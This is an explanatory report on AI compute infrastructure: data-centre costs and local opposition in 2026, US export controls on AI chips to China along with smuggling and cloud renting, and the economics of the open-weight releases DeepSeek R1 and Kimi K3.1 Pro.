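Engineers usually compare these projects by the gigawatt (GW), which is 1,000 MW. Bermudez (2026), in *Not Your Grandfather's Data Center*, reports figures from a talk by Catherine Hunt Ryan of the construction company Bechtel. By her figures, a gigawatt of AI computing costs about $15 billion to design and build, plus $35 billion for chips, and takes more than 5,000 skilled tradespeople at the peak. Epoch AI puts the typical cost at $44 billion, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Its estimates for Abilene and New Carlisle are both about $38 billion per gigawatt, but it appears to apply the same cost per megawatt to both, so neither estimate independently confirms the other. Estimates nearer $30 billion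 usually come from dividing the cost by the power of the whole facility, including cooling.

Construction times vary more than costs. According to GlobeSt (2026), the largest sites take between just over a year and about 3.6 years from the start of construction to operation.

Epoch AI has also modelled what a gigawatt costs per year once the owner spreads the purchase price over the life of the equipment. The answer is about $8.5 billion. The model assumes electricity at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, hardware that draws 71% of its maximum on average, and another 14% for cooling and other overheads. On those assumptions the yearly electricity bill is:

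1,000,000 kW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 ≈ $590 million

That is only 7% of the total, so a data centre's owner can tolerate expensive electricity much more easily than late electricity. Hunt Ryan estimated that a gigawatt site earns $29 million a day. At that rate, a six-month delay would lose more than $5 billion in revenue, while she estimated that a gigawatt of power generation costs a little over $2 billion to build. Bechtel sells fast construction, so it has an interest in making delay look expensive, but even at half her revenue estimate, a company would benefit from building its own gas plant if that saved six months.

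### The few companies that can make the chips

A company with unlimited money would still depend on a handful of suppliers. Making an advanced chip starts with lithography, which prints circuit patterns onto silicon with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells machines that print with it. Inside each machine, a laser produces the light by hitting droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second. ASML ships a few dozen of these machines a year, and they cost more than $200 million each.

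TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the leading AI chips. Nvidia designs chips but owns no chip factories. Buyers can avoid Nvidia, as Amazon did by filling its New Carlisle data centre with its own Trainium2 chips, but TSMC makes those too. Samsung and Intel also have advanced factories, though neither has won much of this business.

The third bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips mounted right beside the processor. Only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make it in large volumes. AI chips need it because they have to read a model's weights from memory again for every token they generate, and even an infinitely fast processor would have to wait for those weights to arrive. The made-up model Ledger has 200 gigabytes of weights, slightly more than the 192 gigabytes of memory on one Nvidia B200 chip can hold.

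Because there are so few suppliers, a government with influence over one of them also has influence over its customers, and the United States has used this against China. A shortage at one supplier can also delay the whole industry.

### The sum for one training run

Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip can perform 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly the speed of an H100, the Nvidia chip that many companies used for training in 2023 and 2024. Waiting and other losses reduce the useful work to 40% of that:

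- 100,000 chips × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second
- 90 days = 7.8 × 10^6 seconds
- total ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

This is about 50 times the calculation that went into Ledger. For the electricity, assume that the chips draw full power throughout, since a chip that is waiting for data still uses a good deal. At Abilene, each H100's worth of computing takes about 0.81 kilowatts, and cooling and other overheads add 14%:

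- 100,000 × 0.81 kW × 1.14 ≈ 92 MW
- 92 MW × 2,160 hours ≈ 200 gigawatt-hours

About 19,000 American homes use that much electricity in a year. The electricity would cost $17 million at the price above, while the whole run, including its share of the cost of the chips and buildings, would cost about $170 million. Actual H100s would need perhaps 60% more electricity, because the newer chips at Abilene do more work per watt.

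The example is close to real practice. In *Frontier training power draw*, Poleg charts Epoch AI's estimates up to August 2026 and finds that the largest single run drew somewhat over 100 MW. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5, its best model in April 2026, at the Abilene campus. Epoch AI estimates that only two of the eight buildings there were running at the time, so a frontier model needed at most a quarter of the campus.

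With fewer chips, the same calculation takes longer. A company with half as many would need 180 days. One with 10,000 chips would need about two and a half years, unless better methods cut the number of FLOP required, and by then its rivals would have built more advanced models. A shortage of chips therefore keeps most companies from reaching the frontier, even though any of them could eventually finish the calculation.

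### What slowed the builders in 2026

High-bandwidth memory competes for factory space with the ordinary memory in phones and laptops, and it takes about three times as much silicon per gigabyte. As AI companies ordered more of it in 2025, memory makers had less silicon left for other customers. By October 2025 SK Hynix had found buyers for everything it would make in 2026. In December Micron announced it would stop selling memory to consumers under its own brand so it could supply its bigger customers. A new memory factory takes years to build, and the shortage lasted through 2026.

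It is hard to tell how much the memory shortage slowed AI. The companies that build data centres can outbid most phone makers, so the shortage may have affected phone buyers more than OpenAI. Between August 2024 and June 2026, the record for computing capacity at a single site doubled every seven months, though it might have grown faster with more memory.

Grid connections were a more visible obstacle, and Hunt Ryan calls power the "binding constraint". A new site may wait years for a connection. *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* (Walton, 2026) describes the queue at ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid. The 474 GW total can't be a forecast of real demand, because Epoch AI expects all the AI data centres in the United States to need only 20 to 30 GW by late 2027 (*What you need to know about AI data centers*). Developers often request power in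 several places and build in one, and each request lengthens the queue for everyone else.

Some builders avoid the queue by generating their own power. Abilene is one of seven American sites in Stargate, OpenAI's building programme with Oracle and the investor SoftBank. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) reports that at least three of the seven will burn gas on site, and that this will probably save time and raise costs.

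Local opposition has grown quickly. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counts at least 75 American projects, worth about $130 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed in the first three months of the year. Fortune (2026) reports that this matched the total for all of 2025, and that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in those three months. The $130 billion includes delayed projects, so the value of the projects that opponents stopped permanently is smaller.

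At least some of the backlash seems to come from people who already see data centres as industrial sites. Arlene Mendler, who lives across the street from the one in Abilene, complained to AP about constant construction noise and bright lights at night, and said the project was practically settled before she heard of it. Her complaints count against the Washington Examiner opinion article *Stop calling it the cloud. It's a factory* (2026), which blames the backlash on people's failure to see how much AI development resembles manufacturing.

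Politicians have responded to voters' discontent with data centres. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) tracked almost 400 new state bills in 12 months. Only 11% of the newer bills offered developers new or larger incentives, down from 32% in Bernard's earlier count. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found that by August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. In September, Loudoun County in Virginia, which has more data centres than almost anywhere else in the world, voted to pause new applications.

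New York went further in July with the first statewide moratorium, which stops new data centres of the largest class for a year. Long and Webb (2026), in *'I wouldn't call it panic'*, report that the industry feared other states would copy it. Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*, reports that a stricter bill was on its way to the governor in December. But none of the seven Stargate sites or the five largest AI data centres now planned is in New York, so the direct effect on frontier AI is probably small.

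Texas matters much more. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott, who was running for re-election, stopped new data centres from connecting to the grid until the state had audited their power and water use, their owners and their tax breaks. He extended the pause to environmental permits on 21 September (Cobler 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*). The research firm BloombergNEF estimated that the audit could cost projects up to $15 billion and delay 49.8 GW of demand (Patel 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). That is more power than all American AI data centres should need by late 2027, so companies might never have built many of these projects even without the audit.

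The pause also had large gaps. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reported that about 300 large projects could face delays, but that the order did not cover many others. The order had little effect on sites already under construction, and Abilene's last four buildings came into service while it was in force, if Epoch AI's dates are right. State regulators were reviewing environmental permits again by 18 November, according to Rains' *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* (2026), which called Abbott the outgoing governor. His order showed that one official can halt approvals across the second-largest American state within a day, but that the halt may last only a few months.

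### Speed without direction

Physical limits make AI development easier to control because they keep large projects few, visible and fairly slow. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites that hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, although Epoch AI has no power to inspect them. A government with inspectors and access to sales records could do better. Few countries have enough power to host many of these sites. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of average power capacity in the United States and 2.5% in China, but around half in France and 90% in Britain.

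Sixteen months from bare land to a working data centre is slow compared with releasing an app, but a legislature can easily spend that long on one bill.

A shortage also limits how fast AI develops, but not in what direction. When memory or power runs short, it goes to the buyer who can pay most or wait longest, whether the chips will be used to search for new medicines or write advertisements. The limits that officials deliberately set in 2026 did little more to influence that direction. Abbott's terms concerned costs, water, the grid and the neighbours. Four days after the August order, OpenAI wrote to him that it would meet the terms and that they largely matched what it already did. It could accept them easily because they didn't affect which models it trained or what safeguards those models had. Turner Lee and West, in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, argue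 for holding the companies themselves accountable, and the exchange in Texas supports their argument.

Stopping one project does not necessarily slow the field either. OpenAI planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW, then moved that capacity to other sites instead. Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW site. If the chips go into a different building at about the same time, a local ban mainly changes where AI is developed. Still, each move causes some delay, and if enough places refuse, builders will run out of good sites with power.

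Debt also pushes owners to keep a finished data centre running. Sacra, an investor-research firm, lists $9.6 billion of debt and a 15-year lease for the Abilene site, and the payments are due even when no one is training a model. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent $413 billion on capital projects in 2025, and Quartz (2026) reports a forecast of $600 billion to $700 billion for 2026. OpenAI describes a "flywheel" in which more compute leads to better models, more customers, more revenue and more compute.

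Electricity is about 7% of the yearly cost of a gigawatt of data-centre capacity, and most of the rest is money the owner has already spent. If revenue fell to half the break-even level, the owner would still lose less by keeping the chips running than by switching them off. A collapse in AI profits could therefore stop new construction without taking much existing compute out of use.

But this lock-in is weaker than for a dam or a nuclear power station. Hunt Ryan expects the buildings to last 30 or 40 years, while owners replace the computing hardware every four to six. Since the hardware is most of the cost, owners must repeat most of their investment each time. Each replacement gives anyone who controls the supply of chips another chance to influence the data centre, even if they had no say in whether to build it.

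### Small models and shared buildings

Critics of this emphasis on physical infrastructure can point out that using AI takes very little of it. Epoch AI estimates that one chatbot query uses less energy than a microwave oven does in 10 seconds. At the efficiency in the example above, a single Ledger summary takes about five seconds of one chip's time. Even Crusoe has opened a $200 million factory to mass-produce small data centres (The Business Index, *Crusoe Built OpenAI's Biggest Data Center Now It's Betting on Tiny Ones*, 2026). Someone who already has the weights of a modest model can run it in an office, and nobody could detect them by looking for substations or studying satellite images.

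A thief could run a few copies of a stolen model on a few dozen chips, which is a good reason to doubt that control of data centres means control of every AI system. The objection is weaker where the number of copies matters, because running a million would take a facility large enough for somebody to notice. Although a single query uses little power, all AI compute together draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York State, and much of that goes to answering queries.

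Data centres also serve many purposes, and their owners can divide a campus among customers or switch it overnight from training to answering questions. A moratorium on building them therefore affects a hospital's translation service as well as the next frontier model, which is one reason it draws more opposition than a rule about training would. But enforcing a rule about training requires someone who can check what the chips are being used for. The Abilene campus looks the same from above whether its chips are used to train GPT-5.5's successor or to help students with their homework.

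## US controls on chip exports to China, 2022 to 2026

A shortage of chips keeps most companies from developing the most advanced AI, and since October 2022 the US government has been trying to create one in China through export controls. These controls are the largest attempt so far to steer AI development through hardware. The US began with an unusual advantage because only a handful of companies can make the chips, and all of them use American technology.

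### What needs a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, writes and enforces the controls. They require sellers to apply for a licence rather than banning sales outright, and BIS normally refuses licences for the best chips. The rules also cover foreign-made chips that use American technology, as Compute Law Blog explains, so they apply to TSMC in Taiwan as well as Nvidia in California. Since late 2023 they have also covered buyers outside China. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes a worldwide licence requirement based on where a company has its headquarters, so a Chinese firm can't avoid it by opening an office in Malaysia.

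BIS ranks chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, times the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or twice as many on 8-bit numbers, and its score is the same either way:

- 990 × 16 ≈ 15,800
- 1,980 × 8 ≈ 15,800

The October 2022 rules required a licence for chips that had a performance score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Because the rules covered only chips that met both thresholds, Nvidia kept the processing speed of its best chips, slowed their links to 400 gigabytes per second, and sold them in China as the A800 and H800.

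A year later BIS dropped the link test and added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area, to stop companies from avoiding the controls by selling several small, fast chips in place of a big one. Nvidia then designed the H20 with a TPP of 2,368, just under the new threshold of 2,400 for chips of its density. The H20 also had very fast memory, which the rules did not yet limit, so it was better at running models than you would expect from its TPP.

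The 2022 rules also covered chipmaking machines, because China could otherwise try to make the chips it couldn't buy. The Netherlands and Japan, home to the other main suppliers of these machines, added their own limits in 2023. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China. In December 2024 the United States extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory.

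### Looser, then tighter

The rules for chips have changed direction several times since then.

| Date | Change in the US rules | Best Nvidia AI chip that a company in China could legally buy |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence for fast chips with fast links | H800 |
| October 2023 | Link test dropped, density test added | H20 |
| April 2025 | Licence for the H20 | None of the main data-centre chips |
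| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | H20 |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 | H200 |
| November 2026 | Licence for chips that Chinese firms rent abroad | H200 on paper, but Nvidia has stopped shipping it |

Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes how the US reversed the ban in July 2025, three months after imposing it. China had retaliated by cutting off exports of rare earth minerals and magnets, which American manufacturers need. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Nvidia had to resume sales to China before China would resume those exports.

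In December 2025 the Trump administration went further by announcing it would approve the H200. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire calls it the most powerful AI chip the United States had ever approved for China. The H200 has the same processing score as the H100, so it is more than six times as fast as the H20. The January 2026 rule made chips eligible if their score was under 21,000 and their memory bandwidth was under 6,500 gigabytes per second. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists conditions, including third-party testing in the United States and certification that American buyers had enough supply. The chips passed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff.

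In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the much broader AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips across most of the world and for some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, which left exporters unsure which older requirements still applied. Quartz (2026) describes reports that Chinese companies may have used the uncertainty to get Nvidia's Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. A year after that announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance that such sales had needed a licence all along.

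The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026, three days after BIS made it public. It came shortly after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over his reported ties to an executive at Megaspeed, though he has since returned. Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents computing to Chinese firms, and US officials are investigating it for possible chip smuggling. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, explains that BIS issued the rule as an "interim final rule", a form often reserved for emergencies, which let the agency skip the usual advance public comment. A government can therefore act on chips very quickly when it wants to, though the US government had known for years about the problem this rule addresses.

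### How Chinese companies got computing power anyway

The simplest way for China to get AI chips under the controls was to buy ones designed to stay within the limits, such as the H20. China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s by the time the United States stopped their sale in April 2025. Their combined rated speed equalled that of about 220,000 H100s, or "H100-equivalents", the unit most researchers in this area use.

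Smuggling was probably a larger source. Allen told Congress in written testimony that there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before October 2023, but that industry sources had told him it was under way by early 2024. The tighter rules had made smuggling more profitable.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) has the most detailed estimate of chip smuggling, working from both ends of the trade. On the export side, indictments and press investigations describe diverted or missing chips equal to nearly 300,000 H100s by the end of 2025. Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of that. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company that passed it on, although the indictment specifies only $510 million that reached China. In the other, Megaspeed had imported about 50,000 more chips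 than Nvidia counted in Megaspeed's data centres. Courts haven't yet ruled on most of these allegations. Epoch AI assumes that investigators detect roughly a quarter of all smuggling, a guess informed by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

On the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers by how many chips each sells in a year. The median estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents from the export side and 700,000 from the dealer side. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Some of the same chips may appear in both sets of evidence, so the agreement between the two sides is weaker confirmation than it seems. Still, other researchers have reached similar figures. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimated 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024 alone, based partly on online listing data that CNAS (2025) calls patchy and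 probably unreliable.

Customs data provides a further check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports an even wider mismatch with Taiwan, where the value of servers China records as imports is 75 times what Taiwan records as exports to China. Most of that gap may be innocent, because China records where a server was made, Taiwan records where it goes next, and the category includes ordinary servers. Prices are better evidence, because servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost about $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far too much for an ordinary server. The paper concludes that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That would be about 1.6 million H100-equivalents if the chips were as efficient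 as those in Abilene, or perhaps 1 million if they were older. This is in the upper half of Epoch AI's range, but it covers most of an additional year.

Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad, and renting may have supplied them with more computing power than smuggling did. A chip in a Malaysian data centre can train a Chinese company's model without entering China. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that BIS began to map this trade after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to it. Nobody has a good estimate of the trade's size. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the ceiling at about 9 million H100-equivalents, the number available to rent out of about 20 million sold from 2022 to 2025. Chinese firms can't have rented all of them, but a tenth would be 900,000, more than Epoch AI's median estimate of the number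 smuggled.

The November 2026 rule is aimed at renting. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere abroad, that supplies a "significant volume" of computing to a company with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined score of 12 million, counted across data centres that work as one:

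12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

The example training run in the last section used 100,000 such chips for 90 days. With 760 chips, the same run would take more than 30 years. A Chinese company can still rent enough chips for a small experiment or a modest service. The rule also requires licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned. It gives data centres that already serve large Chinese customers 90 days to get a licence.

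*Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) reports Alibaba's warning that the rule could affect some of its plans for data centres abroad. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips and that banks have put related loans on hold. They also point out that a Chinese company may still lawfully build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

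Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, used stockpiles of foreign-made parts. A teardown of its best chip of 2025 found processors made by TSMC and memory made by Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had built up large supplies of both, partly through smuggling, and Epoch AI expects it to use up the rest in 2026.

Licensed sales could have brought in more computing power than any of these except perhaps renting. ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports a congressional committee's finding that by May 2026 BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200-class chips to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. If all the approved chips had been delivered, they would have supplied at least as much computing power as Epoch AI estimates was smuggled through 2025.

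They delivered far fewer, partly because of the Chinese government. James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reports that China did not let its companies receive their first H200s until August, and even then required most of each company's allowance to stay outside the mainland. For part of 2026, the Chinese government restricted these chips more tightly than the American government did. On 17 November Nvidia said it would stop selling the H200 in China, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Three days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sales of older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions, so the US still allows some sales that Nvidia has decided not to make.

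### Compute, chips and models

About 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which combines customs records with estimates of Chinese production. The smuggling estimate implies a similar share, since China would have about 9% if the estimated 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are a third of its compute and 3% of the world's. Both figures count only chips located in China, so they understate the compute available to Chinese companies, which also rent chips abroad.

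Huawei's output looks even smaller when compared with Nvidia's. Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* gives a median estimate of 1.5 million Huawei chips in 2026, with the computing power of 880,000 H100s, compared with 5.9 million Nvidia chips, with the computing power of 23 million H100s. The Huawei estimate is based on how many chips the company could equip with the memory available to it, and on each chip's rated speed. About a third of Huawei's chips depend on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

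China's chips are also slower. Huawei's best, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Without extreme ultraviolet machines, China's leading chip factory fits about half as many transistors into each square millimetre as TSMC does. Huawei partly compensates by connecting more chips together, with 384 in one of its systems compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. But rated speeds probably overstate how well Huawei's chips compare, because its software gets less out of each one. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

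The gap between the best models is much narrower. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. It combined scores from many benchmarks into one scale and measured how long Chinese models took to match each level an American model had reached. The method relies on benchmarks, which developers can train for, and it can't include models that companies haven't released.

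The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. At 2.5-fold growth a year, roughly the recent rate for worldwide chip sales, China would need a little over two years to reach today's American total. Yet its models are only months behind, which is hard to explain if compute alone decides how good a model is. Chip renting and smuggling explain part of the difference. Chinese companies also learn from published research and from the outputs of American models, and copying a method usually takes fewer experiments than finding one. A company can also concentrate its chips on one good model, though that leaves fewer to serve customers.

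### Why the model gap cannot settle the argument

The gap between American and Chinese AI models does not by itself show what effect the controls have had, because no one can observe how China would have done without them. Suppose the gap is seven months today. If Chinese companies would have caught up with free access to chips, the controls have set them back seven months. If American companies would have been seven months ahead anyway, because they started earlier and had larger budgets, the controls have had no effect on the gap. If easy access to chips would have given Chinese engineers less reason to economise and left their models ten months behind, the controls have helped China by three months.

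Comparison with the years before the controls doesn't help much in judging their effect, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the October 2022 rules and the industry's spending changed completely. The strength of the controls has also varied. DeepSeek, whose low training costs startled investors in early 2025, had trained on H800s, which Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 rules. Its success was therefore partly a result of a badly set limit, and is little evidence of what a tighter one would have done. Controls also work with a delay, because a company can go on for years using the chips it already has.

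Buyers' behavior when chips are scarce is better evidence of the controls' effect. Epoch AI notes that smuggled hardware can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Buyers would be unlikely to pay that much if the chips were easy to get or replace. SemiAnalysis reports that using Huawei's chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model. Beijing decided in July 2026 to allow some H200 purchases, and *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reports that analysts said Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck". This evidence doesn't show how many months of delay the controls caused, but it is difficult to explain if they had no effect.

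### Delay or substitution

Supporters of the controls emphasise the amount of compute. McGuire, a former US official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that Huawei can't catch Nvidia and that the controls should stay. With a tenth of the world's AI compute, China has fewer chips for experiments, training and running large numbers of AI agents. A shortage may matter most for running agents, since a country can learn a method from a paper but still needs chips to run a million copies of a model.

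Huang has long argued the opposite, and said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". On this view, a ban gives Chinese chipmakers customers they could never have won from Nvidia, and the money from those customers pays for better chips. Sales figures support part of the argument. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* cites a report that Huawei expected $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia, by rated speed, as China's leading source of AI compute because of the pause in official Nvidia exports. According to SemiAnalysis, Chinese engineers have also adapted by finding ways to serve more users with each chip.

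The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, answers that Beijing would have created demand for Chinese chips anyway by keeping American ones out of critical infrastructure. China's refusal to take all the H20s and H200s it was offered supports this. Huang could reply that Beijing became so wary of American chips only after Washington had cut them off, which is probably partly true.

The think tank's stronger answer is that customers help Huawei only if it can make enough chips to sell them, and the controls on machines and memory limit how many it can make. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* also lists the higher cost of manufacturing without the best machines as a main obstacle, along with unreliable software. The two readings are partly about different rules. Blocking finished chips encourages China to make substitutes, but blocking the machines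 keeps those substitutes scarce and slow. For this decade, the production estimates suggest that China has lost more in scale than it has gained in independence.

The balance could change after 2030, when Huawei plans its first AI chip with stacked processor layers, which fit in more transistors without better chipmaking machines. If China builds a complete supply chain of its own, the United States will lose most of its influence over Chinese AI, and selling Nvidia's chips there again will not restore it.

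### One country or the world

Even if the controls have set China back a year, they have slowed AI development worldwide by less than that, and perhaps not at all. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that new computing capacity worldwide is still doubling every nine months. As long as TSMC and the memory makers sell everything they can produce, a chip that doesn't go to China goes to another buyer. The January 2026 rule required exporters to show that sales to China would not leave American buyers short. The controls may have made the frontier advance slightly faster by moving scarce chips towards the companies that were already ahead.

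The controls have had little influence on the direction of AI development either. The November rule does exempt recommender systems, such as those that choose which products or videos to show people, because BIS considers them less dangerous than advanced models. This is a rare attempt to distinguish between uses of AI chips, and it relies on data-centre operators to find out what their customers are doing.

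The controls could still help to slow the frontier indirectly. Amodei argued in 2025 that a lead over China would let American companies spend some time on safety without falling behind. If the lead is seven months, they could spend at most about seven months before a Chinese company caught up, and less if Chinese companies kept learning from the models already released. Export controls can protect or lengthen that lead, but American companies would have to choose to use it for safety work.

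## Published model weights: DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

A Chinese company can send a finished model to the United States by uploading a file, whereas an American chip must be licensed, tested and shipped before it can legally reach China. DeepSeek published R1's weights this way in January 2025, and Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, published Kimi K3.1 Pro's in November 2026. The view that AI is just software fits such models well, because copying published weights costs almost nothing and nobody controls the copies.

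### What a release contains

A release usually consists of the weights, a short program for running them and a licence. It rarely includes the training data or the code that produced the weights. In *Open Language Models*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) reserves the term "open source" for releases that do include them, so that other people can study or repeat the training. None of the 16 notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the information about data that the standard definition of open source requires. Someone who downloads R1 can run and alter it, but can't retrace exactly how DeepSeek made it.

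Copying is cheap even for the largest models. Kimi K3, which Moonshot trained further to make K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion weights and takes up 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, the download takes about three hours:

1.4 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10^9 bits per second ≈ 11,200 seconds

Running a model of that size is much more expensive. The weights alone would nearly fill the memory of eight Nvidia B200 chips, and the model needs more memory for the text it is processing, so a buyer might spend around $1 million on hardware. Most users instead rent the chips or pay a hosting company by the token. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such company, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day.

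### Why nobody can recall a model

A downloaded model can run without contacting its maker, so the maker can't switch it off as the owner of a hosted model can. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) describes the release on Hugging Face. Moonshot could delete the files there, but this would not affect copies on other sites or on machines with no internet connection. Meta sent takedown notices after its Llama model leaked in 2023, but copies kept circulating.

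Licences also do little to control how people use published weights. R1's licence allows almost any use. Moonshot wrote its own licence for K3.1 Pro, but can enforce it only against users it can identify and sue.

A developer that publishes a model's weights also gives up control over the model's behaviour. Users can train away its refusals, usually for a tiny fraction of what the original training cost. When DeepSeek published a better version of R1 in May 2025, users could keep running the original.

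How much this matters depends on what the model can do. A model that is good at finding software flaws becomes less dangerous as defenders use newer models to fix those flaws, but instructions for making a pathogen don't go out of date in the same way.

### What DeepSeek R1 cost

R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. DeepSeek published it on 20 January 2025. A week later Nvidia's shares fell nearly 17% in one day, according to a CNBC report cited in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). Many investors had assumed that only companies with the largest budgets could build such a model, and the press was reporting that DeepSeek had done it for less than $6 million.

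That figure is accurate for what it covers. It comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which describes the earlier model that DeepSeek turned into R1. The report multiplies 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It states that the total leaves out earlier research and experiments. The total also leaves out the cost of owning the chips.

| What is counted | Approximate cost |
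|---|---|
| Final training run of V3 | $5.6 million |
| Further training that turned V3 into R1 | $0.3 million |
| Buying the 2,048 chips used for V3, at an assumed $30,000 each | $60 million |
| All of DeepSeek's servers, as SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 | $1.6 billion |

A company that already had DeepSeek's method and data could have repeated the work for about $6 million in rented computing. Working out the method independently would have cost far more, though nobody outside DeepSeek knows how much.

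*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the simple procedure on which DeepSeek spent the $0.3 million. A program gives the model a question with a checkable answer and collects 16 attempts. It then adjusts the weights so that attempts scoring above the group's average become more likely. In a first version of R1, this raised the score on a high-school mathematics contest from 15.6% to 77.9%. The finished R1 scored 79.8%, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's o1, but o1 did better on graduate-level science questions.

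R1 therefore disproved the belief that only developers with the largest budgets could build a model close to the frontier. It was weaker evidence that chips no longer mattered, since DeepSeek still needed thousands of them. Cloutier and colleagues also claim that "no one actually used R1" for economically valuable work. This is surely too strong, but they have a point, because open models became serious competitors for paid coding work only in 2026.

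### Less compute for the same ability

DeepSeek's low training cost was less exceptional than the usual comparison with GPT-4 makes it look. *LLMs4All* (2025) compares V3's $5.6 million with an estimated $50 million to $100 million for GPT-4, but OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 more than two years earlier. In the meantime, better methods had allowed the whole field to reach the same ability with less compute.

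Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute language models need to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, close to a threefold fall each year. They fitted a curve to results from models released between 2012 and 2023, and their estimates ranged from 5 to 14 months. Amodei guessed in early 2025 that the fall had reached about fourfold a year.

V3 fits this trend fairly well. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) puts its training compute at 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, about a seventh of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. With a threefold annual fall, matching the original GPT-4 would have taken about a twelfth of its compute by then, but V3 was better than that model.

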